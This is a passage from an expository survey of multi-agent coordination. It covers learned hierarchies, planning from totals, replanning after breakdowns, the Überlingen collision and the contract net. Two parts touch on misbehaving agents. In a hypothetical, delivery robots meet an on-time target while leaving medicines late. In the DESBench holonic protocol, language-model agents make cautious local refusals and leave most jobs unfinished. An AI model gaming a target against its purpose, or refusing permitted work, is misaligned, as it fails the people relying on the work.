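One three-level system passed up eight-number summaries instead of full observations. It did much better than the comparison methods on the Balance task, but worse on the Spread task than similar systems that passed up full observations. It had learned to make summaries from which it could reconstruct the observations, whether or not the details mattered for decisions at the level above. Paolo and colleagues suggest training the system to make summaries that improve the team's performance instead.

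The extra levels also raised the number of learning agents from four to seven, and in most versions the top agent received every observation. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of these advantages from the effect of the layers. It also doesn't support the claim that TAG handles larger teams better, because both tasks had four acting agents throughout. An upper agent in TAG sets no goals and cannot overrule anyone, so it acts more like an adviser than a commander.

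*CHMAS* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) returns to explicit assignments. A slow strategic layer sees every agent and the whole environment, while fast "tactical" agents see only their own surroundings, their neighbours and the guidance they receive. The tactical agents choose each move, so in a factory they would count as the operational layer. Feedback also passes up to the strategic layer, whose reward includes a share of the agents' rewards.

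In the test, four agents collected resources on a grid of 25 by 25 cells. Every five steps, the strategic layer assigned each agent a region of 9 by 9 cells. Four such regions cover at most 324 of the 625 cells, so the layer had to keep moving them. Agents earned rewards for collecting resources and lost 0.01 points per step, and another 0.01 for each step outside their region. The strategic layer earned 0.01 for each newly visited cell, plus half the agents' total reward.

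In five runs of 400 training episodes each, the agents' return rose from about −80 to −10 and the strategic layer's from −10 to about 15. The trained strategic layer assigned the agents to separate regions, first in the corners and then in unexplored areas. These results show that both layers learned, but Wang and colleagues did not compare CHMAS with any other method, so four agents without assigned regions might have done just as well.

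The two returns are also hard to reconcile. If each cell counts as new once per episode, coverage earns at most 6.25 points, and adding half of a −10 return lowers that to 1.25. A strategic return of 15 must therefore cover several episodes or use another scale. Wang and colleagues also prove that learning converges under certain assumptions. The proof doesn't show that the resulting plan is good, and it covers a different learning method from the one in the experiment.

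### Choices left to the designer

Moore's taxonomy helps compare these designs, although the paper is conceptual and has no experiments. Besides control and information flow, it covers whether roles and the links between agents can change, and whether layers work at different speeds.

| | Feudal hierarchy | TAG | CHMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the upper level steers | Rewards workers for reaching subgoals | Adds a signal to what lower agents observe | Assigns regions, with a penalty for leaving them |
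| What passes up | The team's reward, in training | Observations and rewards | Positions, visited cells and rewards |
| How long an instruction lasts | 8 steps | 2 steps of the level below, with three levels | 5 steps |
| Roles and links | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

Moore points out that fixed roles make it easier to check a system and to explain who is responsible for what. Agents that can swap roles adapt better when one of them fails or the work changes, but they need a way to decide who takes which role and to avoid switching back and forth. Fixed links between agents are easier to secure, while flexible ones let a team replace a lost leader or route messages around a broken connection. The experiments with all three learned hierarchies kept the same manager and links throughout, so they don't show how such a team would cope if its manager stopped working.

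## How layers fall out of step and how they are realigned

A team can fail even when every layer of its hierarchy has a sensible plan, because the plans may not fit together. An upper layer may plan from totals that hide a shortage, or keep following a plan that is out of date. Two layers may give the same agent conflicting orders. A lower layer may meet its target in a way that defeats the target's purpose.

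### Totals that hide a shortage

Suppose a factory makes two products, P and Q, and customers order 60 of each. The warehouse holds 80 of P and none of Q. An upper layer that sees only totals subtracts the stock of 80 from the demand of 120 and plans to make 40 units. But the factory needs to make 60 of Q, because spare P can't fill orders for Q. Even if the lower layer makes only Q, 20 orders for Q go unfilled while 20 units of P stay on the shelf. Unfilled orders alongside surplus stock are the typical sign of planning from totals.

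The upper layer can avoid it by subtracting stock from demand separately for each product, and only then adding up. If $d_i$ is the demand for product $i$ and $s_i$ its stock, the factory must make

$$\sum_i \max(0,\; d_i - s_i) = 0 + 60 = 60.$$

Production planners call this figure *effective demand*. It is still a single total, so the upper layer doesn't have to plan each product individually.

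A plan for several months has to pass the same test at the end of each month. Let $D_i(t)$ be the demand for product $i$ from the start of the plan to the end of month $t$, and $X(t)$ the total planned production over the same period. The plan must satisfy

$$X(t) \ge \sum_i \max(0,\; D_i(t) - s_i) \quad \text{for every month } t.$$

If customers order another 60 of each product next month, the factory needs to have made 60 units by the end of the first month and 160 by the end of the second. Planning from totals gives 40 and 160, so production is 20 units short in the first month and catches up in the second, when customers buy the spare units of P. The only effect is that 20 orders for Q are filled late. If customers stopped buying P, the spare units would never be used up and the total would stay wrong.

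Passing this test guarantees a workable schedule only if every product takes the same time to make and switching between products takes no time. Suppose a factory has 160 hours a month, each unit takes an hour, and each set-up takes eight. A plan for 150 units seems to fit, but if they belong to three product families, the set-ups take 24 hours and leave time for only 136 units. The upper layer can reserve some hours for set-ups, but reserving too many wastes capacity, and reserving too few produces more plans that the lower layer can't carry out.

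The lower layer therefore also needs a way to send a plan back. *Multi-Level Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wagner, Shapiro and colleagues, 1999) describes such a loop between two components of a single agent. A scheduler proposes a schedule, and a coordination component tries to get the commitments the schedule requires from other agents, such as a promise to finish a task by a deadline or to leave a machine free for an hour. If it can't get them, it adds constraints and the scheduler tries again. If no acceptable schedule can be found, the agents may have to renegotiate their goals. An agent can make failure less likely by securing scarce resources before scheduling, but the paper notes that the agent then has to balance its own needs against those of the others.

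The same loop would work between the layers of the factory, provided the lower layer reports what is wrong. The upper layer can add a constraint such as "make at least 60 of Q this month" to its plan, but "impossible" gives it no information about what to change. If the factory can make only 50 units a month, no revised schedule will help, and the upper layer has to pay for overtime or accept ten late orders.

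### Plans overtaken by events

A plan that was sound when the upper layer made it can also go wrong later, for example because a robot breaks down. Typical signs are agents waiting for parts that will never arrive, or reports that differ more and more from the plan's predictions. The upper layer can replan at fixed intervals or whenever something goes wrong.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose each replanning costs a delivery team two deliveries, because the robots wait for their new instructions. Each breakdown costs four deliveries an hour until a new plan takes account of it. With $\lambda$ breakdowns an hour and a new plan every $T$ hours, the team loses an average of

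$$\frac{2}{T} + 2\lambda T$$

deliveries an hour, since a breakdown waits half an interval on average. The loss is smallest when $T = 1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. If the team instead replans immediately after every breakdown, it loses $2\lambda$ deliveries an hour.

| Breakdowns | Best fixed interval | Hourly loss with fixed intervals | Hourly loss when replanning after each breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 | 0.5 |
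| 4 an hour | 30 minutes | 8 | 8 |
| 16 an hour | 15 minutes | 16 | 32 |

Replanning on exceptions is better when breakdowns are rare, but fixed intervals are better when they are frequent, because one new plan can deal with several breakdowns. The calculation assumes that the team notices every breakdown immediately, which favours replanning on exceptions. Regular replanning can also catch gradual changes that never set off an alarm, if the planner gets fresh information each time.

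Another approach lets the agents near a problem repair their part of the plan, and replans for the whole team only if they can't. Frasheri, Miloradović and colleagues tested this in *GLocal* with ten simulated agents in a 200-by-200-metre area. The agents had 50, 100 or 150 tasks to complete, and zero to seven of them broke down during the work. Each task required one of three types of equipment, and each agent carried one or two types. A central planner made the initial plan. Agents discovered breakdowns when they tried to exchange news with others within 100 metres.

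The study compared three responses to a breakdown:

- With *global replanning*, the agent that discovers the breakdown asks the planner for a new plan. Everyone drops their remaining tasks and waits for it.
- With *local repair*, that agent offers the broken agent's tasks to those within range. Each task goes to a suitably equipped agent that is close to it, or that already has another task nearby.
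- The *hybrid* starts with local repair and calls the planner only if at least one task finds no taker.

With one or two breakdowns, global replanning finished the mission soonest, because the better plan saved more time than replanning took. As breakdowns increased, the hybrid became the fastest. With seven breakdowns and 100 or 150 tasks, global replanning was the slowest of the three. The hybrid made between 1 and 3.5 requests to the planner on average, fewer than global replanning. Global replanning needed the fewest messages between agents and local repair generally the most, with the hybrid usually in between.

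The number of breakdowns at which the hybrid began to outperform the other methods depends on how long the planner takes. A faster planner, or agents that kept working while they waited, would make global replanning more competitive. The local method could also be improved, because it ignores how much work an agent already has. An agent with tasks all over the area is likely to have one close to any new task, so the busiest agents may be given even more work. The hybrid doesn't correct this, because it uses the planner only when no agent takes a task, not when the repaired plan is poor. Frasheri and colleagues didn't test replanning at fixed intervals. Every disruption in their study was a complete breakdown of an agent, so the results may not carry over to problems such as shifting demand.

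A breakdown that no agent notices triggers no repair. To handle this, the study set a timer for each agent that had finished its tasks and was heading back to the depot. When the timer expired, the agents reassigned any task whose status was unknown. Some tasks were done twice because of outdated information, but no task depended on another agent happening to pass the broken one.

### Contrary orders over Überlingen

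On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The official German report, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), found that the Tupolev's crew had received conflicting instructions from an air traffic controller and the onboard collision-avoidance system.

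The controller in Zurich planned the movements of all aircraft in the sector. The on-board system, TCAS, monitored only nearby aircraft and acted as a last defence. When two aircraft with TCAS come dangerously close, their systems coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. Each instruction is called a *resolution advisory*.

Both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. The controller was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The controller was also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert and the main telephone lines.

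| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | An alert warns a controller in Karlsruhe, who tries to phone Zurich but can't get through |
| 21:33:49 | Last moment for the Zurich controller to order a normal descent and keep the required separation |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
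| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU concluded that the crew would probably have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. The controller, who didn't know about the TCAS advisory, considered the problem solved and turned his attention back to the Airbus.

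TCAS can reverse its advisories when a crew does the opposite of what it was told, but only if the aircraft are vertically separated by more than 100 feet in the new direction. The two aircraft descended at nearly the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other, so TCAS never reversed its advisories.

Either plan would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. Under the TCAS plan, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. Under the controller's plan, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed at 36,000 feet. The Tupolev was at 34,890 feet when their paths crossed, so it would have passed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's plan and the Boeing's crew followed the TCAS plan, so both descended.

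The crews should nevertheless have followed the lower layer, TCAS, once it had issued its advice. TCAS had given both crews matching instructions, whereas the controller had instructed only one crew and didn't know what the other was doing. The controller's radar picture also updated only every 12 seconds, and in that time the aircraft came more than four kilometres closer to each other. A safety notice quoted by FlightGlobal gives the same general reason for trusting the on-board system, that its information is more accurate and updates faster than the controller's.

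The crew had no clear rule to apply. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. The BFU listed the contradictory international and national rules among the underlying causes, along with the staffing in Zurich. In October 2002, it recommended that pilots be required to follow an advisory whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous.

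Under *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, published by the CAA, the British aviation regulator, pilots must now follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once they report the advisory, the controller must not try to change their flight path until they report "clear of conflict". The controller becomes responsible for separation again after acknowledging that the aircraft has returned to its earlier clearance. If the aircraft is still returning, the controller must acknowledge this and the crew must acknowledge a new clearance before that responsibility resumes.

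The rule gives authority to the lower layer, the on-board system, only for the short period in which the higher layer, air traffic control, is too slow. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, says most advisories come between 15 and 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest. Controllers plan several minutes ahead, and *ACAS Bulletin 22* criticises pilots who ignored controllers' instructions after merely seeing traffic on the TCAS display.

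People don't always follow a rule, even when it is clear. The journalist David Learmount describes a later near miss in which the crew of a Boeing 767 followed a controller's instruction to climb although the on-board system had told them to descend. The other aircraft was climbing on its own system's instruction, and the two passed within 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. *SIB 2013-11R1*, from the European aviation regulator EASA, warns that crews could read some aircraft manuals as allowing them to disregard an advisory based on what they see. *ACAS Bulletin 19* points out that a controller may also not know about an advisory until the crew reports it. After Überlingen, BFU recommended developing an automatic link to send advisories to controllers.

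### Meeting the target and missing the purpose

Layers can also fall out of step when the lower one follows its instructions exactly. Suppose three robots serve a district that receives 24 nearby orders and 6 distant ones every hour. A robot can deliver 10 nearby orders an hour, but only 5 distant ones. The upper layer's target is to have at least 80% of orders delivered on time, and it rewards the robots for each delivery.

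The robots earn the most by serving nearby customers first. They deliver all 24 nearby orders and 3 of the 6 distant ones on time, a rate of 90%. But if the distant orders are medicines, half of the medicines are late. Delivering all 6 medicines first would leave time for 18 nearby orders, which still meets the 80% target. Because the on-time rate is higher under the worse policy, the upper layer can detect the problem only if it also measures something closer to the system's purpose, such as how many medicines arrive on time.

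It could add a target for medicines, but the next urgent order might be a replacement part for a hospital ventilator. A stated intent, such as putting urgent medical supplies first, would cover both. The robots also need a reward that doesn't penalise them for following that intent, or they would still earn more by serving nearby customers.

Stated intent doesn't settle every trade-off. The robots may still be unable to determine how many ordinary orders can wait for one urgent delivery, or whether a particular order is urgent. Their freedom to depart from the target also makes it harder for the upper layer to tell justified departures from poor work, so it helps if they report each departure and the reason for it.

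Agents can also state their intent and still act in incompatible ways. Everyone involved in the Überlingen collision wanted to avoid it, and ICAO's procedures at the time let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a traffic conflict. BFU considered this freedom incompatible with TCAS, which depends on both crews following its coordinated instructions.

### Four ways to run a simulated factory

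Wang, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) introduced DESBench in *When Does Hierarchy Help?* to test how teams of language-model agents coordinate in a simulated factory. A plant agent sits at the top, with area agents below it and cell agents below those. Each cell runs a group of machines. The agents send jobs through a series of processing stages while coping with breakdowns, set-up times, transport delays and limited storage space. They must also stay within limits on energy, carbon emissions and unfinished work.

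The main tests used five areas and twelve cells, with ten jobs in each run. There were three scenarios. One involved many routing choices, another tempted agents to overuse the fastest cells, and the third made early decisions costly later on. The factory worked the same way under each of four protocols, but these gave the agents different powers:

- *Centralised*: the plant agent assigns each job directly to a cell, which has to accept it.
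- *Hierarchical*: the plant agent chooses an area, the area agent chooses a cell, and the cell has to accept. If the assignment fails, the decision goes back to the plant agent.
- *Heterarchical*: cells can bid for jobs and refuse them, and a mediated process awards the work.
- *Holonic*: cells can refuse jobs, and the area agent tries other cells in its area before turning to the plant agent.

The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash or Qwen-3.5, using either of two software frameworks. Each of these six combinations completed 30 runs per protocol, ten in each scenario. The 15 main metrics covered schedule quality, compliance with limits, coordination overhead and whether the work got finished. The table shows some of these metrics, averaged over the six combinations. Lateness is summed over the finished jobs, and times are in simulation units.

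| Protocol | Jobs finished, of 10 | Time at end of run | Lateness | Limit violations | Decision steps | Messages | Runs that stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 9.8 | 76 | 250 | 32 | 118 | 118 | 3% |
| Hierarchical | 8.9 | 62 | 141 | 52 | 186 | 112 | 20% |
| Heterarchical | 9.5 | 64 | 148 | 55 | 242 | 319 | 9% |
| Holonic | 5.2 | 38 | 68 | 24 | 145 | 93 | 68% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that hierarchy makes scheduling more efficient than central control but suffers from misalignment between levels. The efficiency gain seems real but smaller than it appears in the table. Hierarchical runs ended 19% sooner, partly because more of them stopped before all the jobs were finished. They completed about 11% more jobs per unit of time. Stronger evidence comes from a smaller factory with three areas and nine cells, where both protocols finished every job. There, hierarchy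 took 23% less time and cut total lateness from 113 to 35.

The evidence for misalignment is weaker. In the larger factory, hierarchical teams broke limits about 63% more often than centralised ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to possible delays or misalignment between levels, but they measured neither directly. In the smaller factory, hierarchical teams with the same three levels had fewer violations than centralised ones, 13 compared with 22. The number of violations is also a poor measure of their size. In the larger factory, the total energy used above the limit was only about 2% higher under hierarchy. A more direct test would record how often an area agent's choice of cell broke a limit that the plant agent's choice of area could have respected.

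The holonic protocol had the fewest violations, the earliest finish and the least lateness, but mostly because its teams left so much work undone. Teams running on GPT-5.4 or Qwen-3.5 finished only about three or four jobs out of ten, while Gemini-3-Flash teams finished nine. In the smaller factory, Gemini's main results under the holonic protocol were almost identical to those under hierarchy, which suggests that its cells rarely or never used their right to refuse.

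The right to refuse jobs can't fully explain the unfinished work, because cells also had it under the heterarchical protocol, where GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.5 finished between 8.6 and 10 jobs on average. What happened after a refusal probably mattered too. Wang and colleagues suggest that cautious local decisions kept the holonic teams within their limits but prevented the factory as a whole from making progress.

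The heterarchical protocol kept the plant, area and cell levels and used mediation to award jobs. Cells could compete for work and turn it down, but they couldn't negotiate freely with one another. The results therefore don't measure how well agents coordinate without intermediaries. The high message count comes from this form of bidding, and free peer-to-peer coordination might need more messages or fewer.

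All four protocols also limited each agent to returning the number of a permitted action at each decision, without explanation. A hierarchical team could send a failed assignment back to the plant agent, but the area agent couldn't add in its own words what would have made the assignment work.

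## Whether coherence requires a coordinator with authority

Many of the failures of uncoordinated teams seem to invite the same remedy, which is to put one agent in charge. A tempting argument concludes that nothing else will do:

1. Each agent sees only part of the situation.
2. The best action for one agent depends on what the others see and do.
3. Agents that act on local information alone will therefore sometimes defeat the team objective.
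4. Only an agent with a wider view, and with authority over the others, can supply what is missing.
5. Coherence therefore requires hierarchical control.

Jennings comes close to this argument, writing that since no agent can have a complete picture, the "next easiest way" to get coherent behaviour is to give one agent a wider picture and let it direct the rest. But Jennings doesn't say this is the only way, and adds that it is often impractical, because keeping even one agent informed of everything would swamp the available bandwidth, and if that agent failed, the others would be unusable.

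In almost every real team, each agent sees only part of the situation, and usually the coordinator does too. For example, the controller in Zurich had a wider view than either crew over Überlingen, but didn't know what instructions TCAS had given them.

Agents acting on local information also don't necessarily do badly. The two robots with a joint rule for North, South and West exchanged no messages, yet a planner who saw everything could not have done better. Agents without such a rule will sometimes defeat the team objective, but perhaps too rarely to justify a coordinator. The argument therefore depends mainly on how strongly the agents' choices affect one another, and on whether authority is the only remedy when they do.

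### Tasks whose parts barely interact

The economist Herbert Simon pointed out that many complex systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that their parts interact strongly within themselves but only weakly with one another. One example is a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, almost independently of the other rooms. The whole building takes days, and during that time one thermometer per room is enough to predict what will happen. *Complex systems* (2011) explains that in a fully decomposable system, the behaviour of the whole is the sum of the independent behaviours of its parts.

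The same idea puts a limit on what a team can lose through local choices. Write the team's result as

$$J = \sum_i f_i(a_i) + g(a_1,\dots,a_n),$$

where $f_i$ depends only on agent $i$'s own action $a_i$, and $g$ contains every effect that depends on several agents' actions together. If each agent maximises its own $f_i$, no other set of actions can make the first sum larger. A better joint plan can gain only through $g$, so the team's loss cannot exceed the difference between the highest and lowest values of $g$.

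Suppose ten delivery robots each serve their own district and deliver 10 orders an hour. Their routes meet at nine crossings, and delays at each crossing reduce the team's deliveries by at most half an order an hour. If the robots ignore one another, the team loses at most 4.5 of its 100 orders an hour. If a coordinator's messages and delays would reduce deliveries by more than that, the team is better off without one.

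By contrast, the twelve robots that could choose among three districts made only half their possible deliveries until quotas separated them. Whether a task is nearly decomposable can therefore depend on how someone has divided it.

A designer can begin to check whether coherence requires a coordinator with authority by listing the dependencies between agents. Jennings calls a dependency strong if one agent cannot succeed without something that only another agent can provide, and weak if the help is optional or available elsewhere. Adding more of a scarce resource can remove a dependency that arises from sharing it, but not a dependency between the goals themselves.

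The next step is to measure the dependencies, for example by comparing how two agents perform in a simulation when they plan together and when they plan separately. Suppose robots A and B share a charging point and lose three orders an hour by ignoring each other, while C and D share a lift and lose two. Each of the other four pairs loses 0.1. If these losses simply add up, coordinating A with B and C with D would recover 5 of the 5.4 orders lost each hour, and no agent would need to see all four robots.

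The designer should also test whether an agent would choose differently if it knew what another had seen, because the limit on the loss assumes that each agent already has the information relevant to its own part. In the evacuation problem, the agents had a single choice to make, but the facts they needed were spread among them.

Weak effects can also add up. A hundred robots form 4,950 pairs, so a loss of 0.01 orders an hour per pair comes to almost 50 orders an hour. In Braess's road network, delays of a hundredth of a minute added 15 minutes to everyone's journey. The test therefore has to cover the whole team over a long period. Where small effects build up, a published total or average may be enough to correct them, much as one thermometer per room was enough to track the building's temperature.

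Some connections don't fit any neat division of a system into parts. *The architecture of complexity*, an introduction to a reprint of Simon's essay, warns that complex systems are not nested like Russian dolls. *Complex systems* gives the example of a business lobby group that influences both government policy and a healthcare system's strategy. Such links make it risky to treat the parts separately. A strict chain of command also handles them badly, because agents in different branches have to communicate through a common superior.

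Simon uses "hierarchy" to mean parts within parts. A building divided into rooms, which are divided into cubicles, is a hierarchy in this sense, although no part controls another. Simon's view that complex systems are usually hierarchical therefore does not by itself support hierarchical control.

### Exchanging plans

When agents depend strongly on one another, they may lack information, agreement, or a way to settle disputes. Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*, point out that when several incompatible plans would each work, the agents may be unable to choose parts that fit together. A coordinator could choose a plan for them, but they might also settle on one by telling one another what they intend to do.

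Durfee and Lesser (1987), in *Using Partial Global Plans to Coordinate Distributed Problem Solvers*, introduced a method for this, now known as partial global planning:

1. Each agent makes its own plan and summarises its goals, their order, the expected results and the time each will take.
2. It sends the summary to selected agents.
3. An agent that receives a summary looks for goals that belong to the same larger effort as its own, and combines them into a partial global plan.
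4. It rearranges its own work to fit, or suggests moving tasks from overloaded agents to idle ones.
5. As events change the plans, the agents send updates, but only about significant changes.

Suppose two nodes are tracking vehicles. Only node 1 covers the west, only node 2 covers the east, and both cover the middle, where the signals are strongest. Each region takes ten minutes to analyse. If both nodes start with the middle, they duplicate ten minutes of work and finish after 20 minutes. If they exchange plans and divide the middle between them, they finish after 15 minutes.

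The exchange can also go wrong. If both nodes drop the middle from their plans because each sees that the other plans to cover it, neither covers it. A rule that the lower-numbered node keeps any disputed region would prevent this, but someone has to give both nodes that rule beforehand.

Durfee and Lesser acknowledge that agents' information about one another's plans may be incomplete, out of date and inconsistent. Their agents agree on a common plan when they can, and otherwise form their own plans, aiming for satisfactory cooperation. Jennings notes that plans may change so quickly that agents never fully agree, and that inaccurate information about others' plans may be worse than none. Reporting every small change doesn't solve this, because each report can cause other agents to revise their plans and send reports of their own.

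### Bidding for tasks

The contract net supplies less information about everyone's plans but gives agents a definite way to divide up work. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, describes a network that monitors traffic. Some nodes have computing power but no sensors, while others have sensors but little computing power. They divide the work as follows:

1. A node that needs sensor data becomes the manager of that task and announces it. The announcement describes the task, who may bid, what a bid must contain and the deadline.
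2. Sensor nodes compare the announcements they receive and bid to the nearest manager, because communication is easier over short distances.
3. The manager chooses bidders that together cover its area with a suitable mix of sensors.
4. The chosen nodes carry out the task and report the results. They can also divide it further and announce the pieces.

Any node can manage one task while working on another. If a contractor fails, its manager can announce the task again, and no single failure can block the bidding everywhere.

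A team can lose points when a manager doesn't know about other tasks. Suppose one manager needs an inspection and another needs something lifted. Robot R has an arm and robot S doesn't. The table shows how many points each robot would earn for the team.

| | Inspection | Lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Robot R | 10 | 8 |
| Robot S | 9 | Not possible |

The inspection's manager chooses R because it is one point better than S. Under Smith's rules, bids are binding and a robot finishes one task before starting the next, so the lifting has to wait until R is free. If it can't wait that long, the team earns 10 points instead of the 17 it would get by sending S to the inspection and R to the lifting.

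Prices could correct the choice without giving anyone authority over both managers. If R charged 8 points for giving up the lifting, R would be worth only 2 to the inspection's manager, who would choose S. But R would need to know about the lifting before bidding, and both managers would have to value tasks on the same scale. Smith doubts that a single number is generally enough, because using one assumes that all nodes agree on what makes a task important.

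A coordinator that didn't know about the lifting would also send R to the inspection. Its authority would help only if it could call R back when the lifting came up. Contracts could also allow such interruptions, but Smith had not yet decided when one task should interrupt another.

The contract net does involve some authority. A robot that has bid must accept the award, and the manager can end the contract early. Horling and Lesser also note that repeated contracting builds a hierarchy of managers and contractors. But this authority covers only one task and ends with it, and as Durfee points out, no agent is forced into a contract. Even when a manager sends a task directly to a node without inviting bids, which Smith allows, the node can refuse and give its reasons.

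Smith considers the contract net best suited to problems that divide into relatively independent subtasks. Durfee explains that the protocol can set up a network of sensors to track vehicles but isn't enough to run one, because the links between agents' results depend on where the vehicles go. The contract net therefore works best on tasks where the case for a coordinator is already weak.

### Commitments to the team

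Cohen and Levesque's *Teamwork* (1991) contrasts ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following signs and rules, but they aren't a team. Convoy drivers have decided to travel together, which changes their obligations to one another.

In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) show why individual intentions are not enough to keep a convoy together. Suppose one driver leads and another follows until the follower knows the way home. Each intends to do this and knows that the other does too. If the leader realises that both are lost and the plan is now impossible, nothing in the leader's own intention rules out driving off. If the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may assume that the follower now knows the way, and carry on alone. Even if the leader would in fact stop, the follower may be afraid to pull over in case the leader misunderstands.

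Levesque and colleagues' remedy is a joint commitment. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal if they mutually believe that they haven't yet achieved it and that both want to. *Mutual belief* means that both believe something, both believe that the other believes it, and so on without end. The commitment lasts until they mutually believe that they have achieved the goal, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it no longer applies. Until then, each agent must do one of the following:

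- keep pursuing the goal
- if it has privately found that the goal is achieved or impossible, make this known to the other.

An agent may therefore stop working on an impossible goal, but it must tell its teammate. The teammate can count on being told, so it can keep working until then, even if it suspects a problem.

Jennings extends this to agents whose separate tasks affect one another. In one example, an agent that finishes a task tells every agent whose work is related to it. If it gives up on the task, it tells the agents that strongly depend on it, and tells weakly dependent ones only if the communication channel isn't overloaded.

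Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* shows why such duties are needed. It describes simulated attack helicopters, each flown by its own program. The programmers wrote specific coordination plans, which were adequate for two or three pilots but failed repeatedly in exercises in 1995 and 1996 that had more pilots and more complicated missions. Having a commander didn't make the team coherent. In one case, the company commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the others at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the company waited indefinitely for its report.

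Tambe replaced the specific plans with a general set of teamwork rules called STEAM. When an agent finds that a team task is finished or impossible, it has to make sure its teammates know before the task can end. A crashed scout can't notify its teammates, so STEAM also has agents monitor whether their teammates can still do their parts. If the team loses an agent whose role is essential, another with the right abilities takes over, unless its current duties are also essential.

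STEAM doesn't require a message every time. An agent sends one only if

$$\tau\,C_m > C_c,$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that its teammates don't already know, $C_m$ is the cost of the resulting miscoordination and $C_c$ is the cost of the message. Pilots flying in good visibility don't announce that they have reached a point on the route, but they do report enemy tanks, since a mistake about those would be costly.

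Mutual belief, also called common belief, can be hard to reach, but Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach it. Suppose messages may get lost, and each of two agents will act only if it is certain that the other will. The first agent sends a message and waits for a reply. The second can't be sure its reply arrived, so it waits for a confirmation, and so on. No finite number of messages will make both certain. In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) show that agents can act jointly without common belief. A variant of it tied to the agents' actions is, in a sense, both necessary and sufficient, so the original theory's requirement was stronger than teams need.

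Disagreement is a more serious problem for a team in which no agent has authority, because no joint commitment forms if one agent refuses. STEAM avoids this by having a team leader propose each team task, and a subordinate that initially disagrees accepts the leader's choice. Tambe leaves negotiation between agents as an open problem.

### A record that everyone can read

Agents can also coordinate without sending messages to particular teammates. In a *blackboard system*, they post partial results to a shared store that other agents can read. Durfee describes a version for design problems, in which an agent can propose a new solution, extend someone else's, criticise it, or relax its own requirements. A blackboard is useful when an agent doesn't know whom its choice will affect. An engineer who changes the size of a car's engine can post the new dimensions without first working out which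 colleagues need them.

Insects coordinate in a similar way, which biologists call *stigmergy*. Ants of many species leave a scent trail as they return from food, and other ants tend to follow the strongest scent. If one route is half as long as another, an ant can make twice as many trips along it in the same time, so scent builds up faster there and attracts more ants. The scent on less-used routes evaporates. The colony can settle on the shorter route without any ant comparing the two.

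This feedback can also preserve a poor choice. If a shorter route opens after the ants have established a strong trail, they may keep following the old one. Durfee describes a similar problem in computer systems, called *distraction*, in which agents that share too many results can all end up working on the same part of a problem and neglect the rest.

A record of past work may also fail to prevent clashes over what to do next. Two robots can both read that nobody has claimed North and set off at the same moment. The store can prevent this by accepting one claim at a time and rejecting any later claim to the same site. This fixed rule settles the dispute regardless of which robot is better suited to the job. But every agent depends on the store, so its failure could stop the whole team.

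### What the designer decides beforehand

Defenders of hierarchical control can reply that these methods only appear to do without a central authority, because a designer gave all the agents compatible rules in advance. In situations the rules don't cover, the agents may settle their conflicts slowly or not at all.

| Method | What the designer has to decide | What can happen when agents disagree |
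|---|---|---|
| Partial global planning | What a summary contains and which changes are significant | Agents follow inconsistent plans |
| Contract net | What the messages mean and how to rank tasks and bids | Each manager chooses for its own task |
| Joint commitments | When to end a team task and which roles are essential | No commitment forms, or a leader decides |
| Shared record | What agents may post and how to treat rival entries | Rival solutions stay on the record |

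The designer often plays a substantial part. Smith admits that deciding what the messages should contain for a particular problem remains difficult for the user. Jennings notes that a designer may require a whole community to follow one convention, and compares Shoham and Tennenholtz's "social laws" to traffic rules.

But authority at design time is different from authority at run time. A designer chooses rules for situations that might arise and may have no further influence once the agents start work, while a coordinator can overrule agents as situations arise. Hierarchical control requires run-time authority, so the fact that a team had a designer doesn't show that it needs a hierarchy. Hierarchies need designers too, since someone has to decide who reports to whom and what each level may order.

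Even a central designer isn't always necessary. Claus and Boutilier's pairs of learning agents settled on conventions through repeated play, and ants' behaviour evolved. But conventions that arise this way may not work with unfamiliar agents, which is a good reason to have a designer choose one convention for all agents.

The reply is stronger for situations the designer didn't foresee. The early helicopter teams failed because their programmers couldn't plan for every combination of events. STEAM's general rules covered far more cases, but STEAM still relied on a leader when agents disagreed about what to do.

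### When someone has to decide

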